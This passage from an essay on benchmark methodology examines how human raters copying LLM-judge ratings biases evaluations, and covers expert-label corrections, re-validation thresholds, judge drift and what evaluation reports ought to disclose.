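With honest ratings, the last column would be about 95% in every row. When the human sample grows from 400 to 1,600, the typical interval no longer contains the true value, even though an evaluator would expect a larger sample to give a more trustworthy result.

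Dropping the judge would not solve the problem. The contaminated ratings alone also average 73%, because 70% of them have a pass rate of 70% and the other 30% have a pass rate of 80%. Changing the weight λ doesn't help either, since λ only sets the mix of two estimates that both converge to 73%.

Raters may also copy from a different model than the one the evaluator uses as a judge. The bias is then c, the share of ratings copied, times the difference between that model's pass rate and people's. If people would pass 70% of the answers, but raters copy 30% of their ratings from a model that passes 60%, the estimate settles at 67%.

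Copying can also create a false gap between systems. In the earlier example, a biased judge put system A 20 points ahead of an equally good system B. Correcting the scores with honest human ratings would remove the whole gap, but if raters copied 30% of their ratings from that judge, A would still lead by six points.

If a model produced 1% of the supposedly human ratings, matching the rate of model use that Sehgal and colleagues measured on Prolific, a ten-point judge error would leave a bias of 0.1 points after correction. The bias would exceed three points if the share were a third, the rate early studies found for written summaries on Mechanical Turk. Ratings made with open model assistance can cause the same bias if raters adopt the judge's suggestions, as most workers did in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment.

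### Why the ratings alone don't reveal the copying

With 30% copying, 1,000 answers would on average produce the following table.

| | "Human" passes | "Human" fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 702 | 98 |
| Judge fails | 28 | 172 |

A group of honest raters who were slightly more lenient and agreed with the judge slightly more often would produce the same table. No calculation based on these four numbers can distinguish the two groups, and collecting more ratings would only make the estimates of those numbers more precise.

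Raw agreement with the judge rises to 87%, as it did with openly adopted suggestions, and the standard error with 400 human ratings falls from 2.1 points to 1.8. Contamination in a pilot study would also lead the evaluator to collect too few human ratings. The copied ratings raise ρ² from 0.30 to 0.44, so Kim's formula would give a sample size of about 117 human ratings instead of 145.

Detecting whether crowd workers copy their ratings from a model requires outside information or an additional assumption. Zhang and colleagues have the evaluator collect ratings from a popular chatbot and compare only items that the chatbot rated the same. Two people who judge for themselves should still agree more often when they rate the same item than when they rate different ones, because both notice things that the chatbot's rating doesn't capture. If raters simply copy the chatbot, this extra agreement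 should mostly disappear.

Zhang and colleagues tested their assumptions on two sets of subjective labels with five types of language model. People's ratings kept more of this extra agreement than the models' ratings did, as long as the evaluator used the same model as the raters who copied. The check can help identify raters who copy some answers outright, but it is much less effective at detecting those who form an opinion and then adjust it after seeing the chatbot's. It also needs several raters per item, and there may be too little extra agreement to measure on tasks where people rarely agree.

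Another solution is to correct the human ratings in the same way as the model's. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) have experts decide the correct label for a random subset of the human-rated items. The evaluator uses the expert labels to estimate the average error in the human ratings, then uses the corrected human ratings to estimate the error in the model's ratings.

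Suppose that experts working without AI check 200 of the 1,600 contaminated ratings in the example, and that honest raters would always have agreed with the experts. The experts' labels reveal the three-point bias, and correcting for it returns the estimate to 70%, with a standard error of about 1.9 points. The standard error would be 2.9 points using only the model ratings and the 200 expert labels, so the contaminated ratings are still useful. Real raters also make their own mistakes, which reduces this benefit. In simulations and in tests with Wikipedia comments, Chew and Williams found that correcting with both contaminated ratings and expert labels gave a typical error 10–17% lower than correcting with expert labels alone.

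Evaluators often ask experts to settle only disputed items, such as those on which the rater and the judge disagree. The experts then never see ratings copied from the judge, because those ratings always agree with it. Chew and Williams allow evaluators to check disputed items more often, as long as every item has a known chance of selection above zero. Their method also assumes that the experts' labels are correct. If the experts copy from the judge too, part of the judge's error remains in the estimate.

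## Keeping a human reference that can be trusted

Statistical corrections are only as good as the human ratings behind them. A benchmark's owner therefore needs a human reference set of items that people have labelled without AI help, and has to maintain it because systems, judges and raters all change.

### Choosing and supervising raters

The table compares four sources of raters. Most of the figures come from studies discussed earlier. The expert sample comes from *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of AI peer reviewers that is unrelated to the preference dataset of the same name. In that sample, 15 senior researchers re-scored material from 25 papers. The last column gives the share of people who failed at least one of the five detection tests that Zhang, Walatka and colleagues used.

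| Source | Example of scale | Known pay | Failed a detection test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open crowd (Mechanical Turk) | 400 responses | About $15 an hour | 41% |
| Vetted panels | 2,500 workers | No comparable figure | 6–20% |
| Experts | 15 researchers, 25 papers | Above $50 an hour on some contracts | Not measured |
| In-person sessions | 211 people | No published price | 2.4% |

Expert ratings cost more than crowd ratings mainly because they take longer. At $15 an hour and two minutes per rating, 490 crowd ratings cost about $245 in wages. At $50 an hour, 490 hour-long expert comparisons cost at least $24,500. Crowd ratings can't replace expert ones if the benchmark makes a claim about professional quality. For questions of taste or offence, a broad panel is better, because 15 specialists can't represent the public.

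Employing raters directly gives a benchmark's owner more control but usually narrows the range of people. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) used an internal labelling team with training and continuous quality feedback, but all its annotators were in North America. Owners should also avoid rating their own benchmark's items. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers in which people evaluated long texts written by models. Among the papers that described their raters, 13% used their own authors as raters, who usually hope for a particular result.

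Supervision is the surest way to know that raters work alone. In a supervised session, the owner provides the computers, blocks chatbots and collects phones. Supervising every rating is too expensive, but the owner can have a panel rate most items remotely and invite randomly selected members to rate some of the same items under supervision. Random selection matters because people who live near a laboratory may differ from the rest of the panel.

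Suppose a model judge agrees with supervised raters on 82% of items and with remote raters on 87%. If copying explains the whole difference, the remote raters copied about 28% of their ratings from the judge (0.05/0.18). People may also rate more carefully when someone is watching, so the owner should treat the 28% as a reason to investigate.

### Protecting and renewing the items

Developers can train their systems on any item they have seen, so a benchmark's owner has to keep some items private. This is difficult with commercial models because evaluators usually have to send each prompt to the developer's servers. One solution is to use each private item in a single round of testing and then publish it. Outsiders can then inspect the old items while the next round's items stay secret, and the owner never has to share the human labels.

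Secrecy makes it harder for readers to check the benchmark. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, face a similar problem with tests of chemical and biological capabilities, where publishing some details could help people misuse AI. They recommend giving those details to an independent body, such as a national AI security institute, and including that body's statement in the report. A benchmark's owner could do the same with private items.

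People also have to check the test items for mistakes. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) compared people and models at spotting doubtful items in BLiMP, a grammar test made of sentence pairs. A panel of models found 11% of the doubtful pairs and one person found 47%, so a benchmark owner who let models clean the reference set would keep most of its errors. The panel had higher overall accuracy than the person, 94.9% compared with 86.9%, but only 5.5% of the pairs were doubtful, so approving every pair would have scored 94.5%.

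The reference set needs a fixed part and a renewed part. In the fixed part, the items and their human labels stay the same, so a change in results can only come from the judge. *Who Drifted* used such a set to monitor a judge that silently switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs.

The fixed items can't show how the judge handles new kinds of answers or requests. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to mean an unchanged judge's loss of agreement with people when the cases change. The renewed part therefore has to contain recent requests and outputs from current systems, with ratings from current raters. There is no established interval for renewing it, but a benchmark that tests new systems every month will need fresh items more often than one that tests them once a year.

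### A rule for re-validation

A calendar alone is a poor guide, because a judge can change the day after a yearly check. The following events should trigger a new check:

| Event | What the owner does | Fresh human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| New judge version | Have both versions score the existing reference set | None at first |
| New family of systems | Have people rate its outputs | About 490 |
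| New kinds of requests | Have people rate a sample of them | About 490 |
| Scores near the human ceiling | Have people compare the leading systems directly | 2,400 or more for a 52–48 preference |

The human ceiling is the point at which the scores can't distinguish a system's work from a good professional's. On GDPval, that would be a win rate near 50%. At that point, the differences between systems are often smaller than the judge's errors, and non-expert raters may no longer notice them.

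The figure of 490 comes from a worked example. Suppose the owner requires the judge to agree with people on 82% of answers and wants to detect a change of five points. The number of fresh ratings needed is

n = [1.96·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²,

where p₀ is the required agreement (0.82) and p₁ is the lower value (0.77). The factor 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop to 77%. The result is about 490 ratings, each on a different, randomly chosen item. GDPval's nine comparisons per model on the same task would count for fewer than nine, because they share the task's peculiarities.

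With 490 ratings, the owner can fix the decision in advance:

| Answers on which judge and people agree | Decision |
|---|---|
| 419 or more (above 85%) | Investigate whether raters copied from a model |
| 392–418 (80–85%) | Pass |
| 386–391 | Collect more ratings |
| 385 or fewer (below 79%) | Fail |

A pass means the owner can be about 95% confident that agreement has not fallen to 77%. Unusually high agreement also needs an explanation, since it could result from copying as well as from an improved judge.

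This calculation treats 82% as a fixed requirement. If the 82% is an estimate from a first round of ratings, and the owner wants to know whether agreement has changed since that round, each round needs about 1,020 ratings. With only 400 in the first round, the owner would detect a five-point drop only about three quarters of the time, however many new ratings they collected, so it is worth paying for a large first round.

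Published samples are usually much smaller. In the review by Mei and colleagues, the papers that reported agreement between raters based it on a median of 190 items, which gives a margin of error of about 5.5 points at 82% agreement. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) requires at least 80 items and four annotators to test whether a model can replace a rater. That is enough to reject a very poor judge, but the margin of error at 82% agreement would be more than eight points.

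He et al. offer a sensible way to decide how much change is acceptable. Two separate groups of people rate the same items, agreement is measured within each group, and the difference between the two results sets the tolerance for the model. An owner could use the same comparison to decide whether five points is too strict or too lenient for a particular task.

Frequent checks also need stricter limits. An owner who runs a separate test every month, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if nothing changes. *Who Drifted* simulated an evaluator who repeated an ordinary test after every new observation, and 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed produced a false alarm. The owner can divide the 5% risk among the planned checks or use a method designed for continuous monitoring.

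### When the check fails

The owner should stop publishing the judge's scores and mark those since the last successful check as provisional. The owner should then check whether the judge's scores on the fixed items have changed.

If a new judge scores outputs differently from the old one, Zhang and Yang recommend calibrating its scores if they have shifted uniformly, rescoring the old outputs if the order has changed, and not using the judge if it gives nearly everything the same score. Rescoring makes old and new results comparable, but it doesn't show that the new order matches human judgement, so the new judge still needs to pass a check against human ratings.

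If the judge's scores on the fixed items haven't changed, the judge is probably inaccurate on the new outputs. When its squared correlation with human ratings falls below 0.2, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends either using the human ratings alone or improving the judge and testing it on separate data. If the owner adjusts the judge's prompt until it agrees with the 490 fresh ratings, those ratings can no longer be used to estimate how well it will do on other answers, so the next check needs new ones. The paper also recommends collecting at least 30 human labels per condition. That may be enough to begin correcting a score, but it is far too few to detect a five-point change.

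### What a report should disclose

Readers need to know what help the raters were allowed to use and how the owner checked that they followed the rules. They also need the exact judge version, the agreement between people, the agreement between the judge and people, and both results for each system. An invented example shows that this needn't take much space:

*In September 2026, 40 pharmacists rated 490 answers in supervised sessions. They could use a printed drug reference but no AI. Two pharmacists rated 200 of the answers and agreed on 86%. The judge, whose exact version is in the appendix, agreed with the pharmacists on 82% of all answers: 84% for system A and 79% for system B. It wrongly passed 15 of A's answers and 38 of B's.*

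The last sentence matters most for the ranking. Agreement differs by only five points, which could be chance, but most of the judge's extra errors favour B. A report that gave only the 82% would not show this.

Results by system can also show that a judge works on one kind of text but not on another. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compared situation reports written by professionals and by models. GPT-5.6 Luna's kappa with the human labels was 0.76 on the professionals' reports but only 0.47 on the models' reports. All four judges met the study's threshold of 0.7 on raw agreement, but only one met it on kappa. The original plan hadn't specified which measure to use, so the owner should also report which measure and threshold they chose before seeing the results.

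The choice of agreement measure can make a judge look much better. In *PRISM*, Gemini's and the experts' ratings of flaw severity were always within one point of each other, yet their weighted kappa was only 0.33. On a short scale, scores can easily fall that close by chance.

Small samples produce wide margins of error. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports that its judge matched 68% of 50 expert judgements (interval 54–80%), while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. These figures don't establish that the judge was better than an expert. *ProactBench* (2026) had only about four human-rated items for each combination of model and situation, and acknowledges that this is too few to estimate agreement for each model.

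A larger human sample lets researchers measure agreement separately for different kinds of request. For *SciIntBench* (2026), three people labelled 1,000 model responses, 200 for each of five ways of phrasing a request. They agreed on 90.5–93.2% of the responses overall, but agreement was lowest on requests with a hidden purpose, both among the three people and between them and the judges.

Some papers use models as well as people to check a judge's ratings. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses four people and two models, and reports the judge's agreement with each group and with both combined. Only the figure for the people measures agreement with human judgement.

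### Published checklists and actual practice

Existing checklists cover much of this list but leave out the raters' use of AI. The Responsible NLP checklist, which authors complete for major language-technology conferences, includes questions about annotators' instructions, recruitment, pay and backgrounds, and about the authors' own use of AI assistants. STREAM's summary checklist covers the sample of human graders and their agreement, the model behind an automatic grader, and whether anyone compared that grader with people or with other automatic graders. A report could satisfy this last item by comparing the grader only with another automatic grader. For human baselines, STREAM's checklist covers how the developer recruited people, how they performed and how their test differed from the AI's.

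*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) also offers a checklist for researchers, which includes validating a judge separately for each quality it measures. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) provides one for a neighbouring field.

| Disclosure | Checklist that asks for it | Share of papers that report it |
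|---|---|---|
| Where raters came from | Responsible NLP, STREAM | 35% |
| AI use permitted to raters | Neither | No figure |
| Agreement between people | STREAM | 46% |
| Comparison of judge and people | STREAM, Yang and colleagues | About 35% of papers with a model judge |

The first two percentages come from Mei and colleagues. They gave papers credit for even brief information, but most papers reported seven or fewer of 20 basic details. No paper chose its sample size with a power analysis, the kind of calculation that produced the 490. Papers that used human ratings to check a model judge were not noticeably better documented.

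The last percentage comes from Yang and colleagues, who used language models to extract information from 3,334 papers on text generation. In 2025, 46% of all papers used a model judge, 43% used human evaluation and 16% compared the two, so roughly a third of the papers with a model judge had validated it. Of the 179 papers that used both methods without comparing them, about three quarters had measured at least one quality with both and so could have made the comparison.

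Requiring a checklist doesn't guarantee useful answers. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined the forms for 3,214 accepted papers. They judged 44.9% of the explanations for "no" answers to be poor, often because they were very short or empty, and found logical contradictions in 6% of the forms. Publishing the individual ratings, as *ProactBench* does, is more useful because readers can recalculate the agreement.

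### Scoring outcomes instead of opinions

A benchmark's owner can avoid some of these problems by measuring what happens after people use a system's work, such as whether a program passes its tests, a patient recovers, or a customer keeps using a product. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of ways to make web pages more prominent in AI answers, recommends keeping at least one measure that needs no judge, such as whether the answer cites a page or a user clicks on it.

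Raters can also check their judgements against real outcomes. In *Deep Research for Recommender Systems* (2026), raters scored shopping reports on six qualities, judging accuracy against the item the customer actually bought. This limits how far a persuasive report can mislead them. But a purchase also depends on price and availability, and doesn't prove the customer was happy with the item.

Other outcomes are slow or expensive to measure. An evaluator can compare a revenue forecast with the actual revenue a year later, but one accurate forecast may be luck. To show that medical advice raises recovery from 80% to 82%, a randomised trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group. Developers can also optimise for outcomes, for example with headlines that attract clicks without helping readers. Usage figures may stop measuring human behaviour if AI agents do the clicking and buying.

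For some questions, no outcome can replace human judgement. Whether people prefer one poem to another, or find a joke offensive, is a fact about those people. A model can predict what they will say, but only their answers can show whether it is right. Behaviour is a poor substitute for asking them, since people may close the window either because a reply offended them or because they got what they needed.

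### Unaided or AI-assisted people

If professionals now do their work with AI, there is a good case for using AI-assisted people as the reference. A company that wants to know whether a system can replace its analysts has to compare it with analysts who use their usual tools. If the system wins 55% of comparisons with unaided analysts and 45% with assisted ones, the second figure is more relevant to the company.

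The same argument can apply to ratings. If a hospital's doctors will use an AI assistant to check a system's letters, assisted ratings better predict which letters they will approve. Insisting on unaided raters could also leave the owner with an unrepresentative group, as METR's trouble recruiting programmers suggests.

However, an assisted reference changes whenever the assistant does. A system's win rate could fall from 55% to 45% because the analysts got a better assistant, even if the system and the analysts' own skills stayed the same. Assisted ratings are also unsuitable for checking a model judge if the assistant shares the judge's mistakes, because the ratings and the judge will agree where both are wrong.

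A benchmark's owner needs unaided raters to claim that people prefer a system's answers, but AI-assisted raters to claim that the system's work passes professional review as firms now conduct it. When raters are assisted, the report should name the assistant and its version. A random group of unaided raters is still worth keeping, because it shows how much of a change in the scores comes from the assistant.
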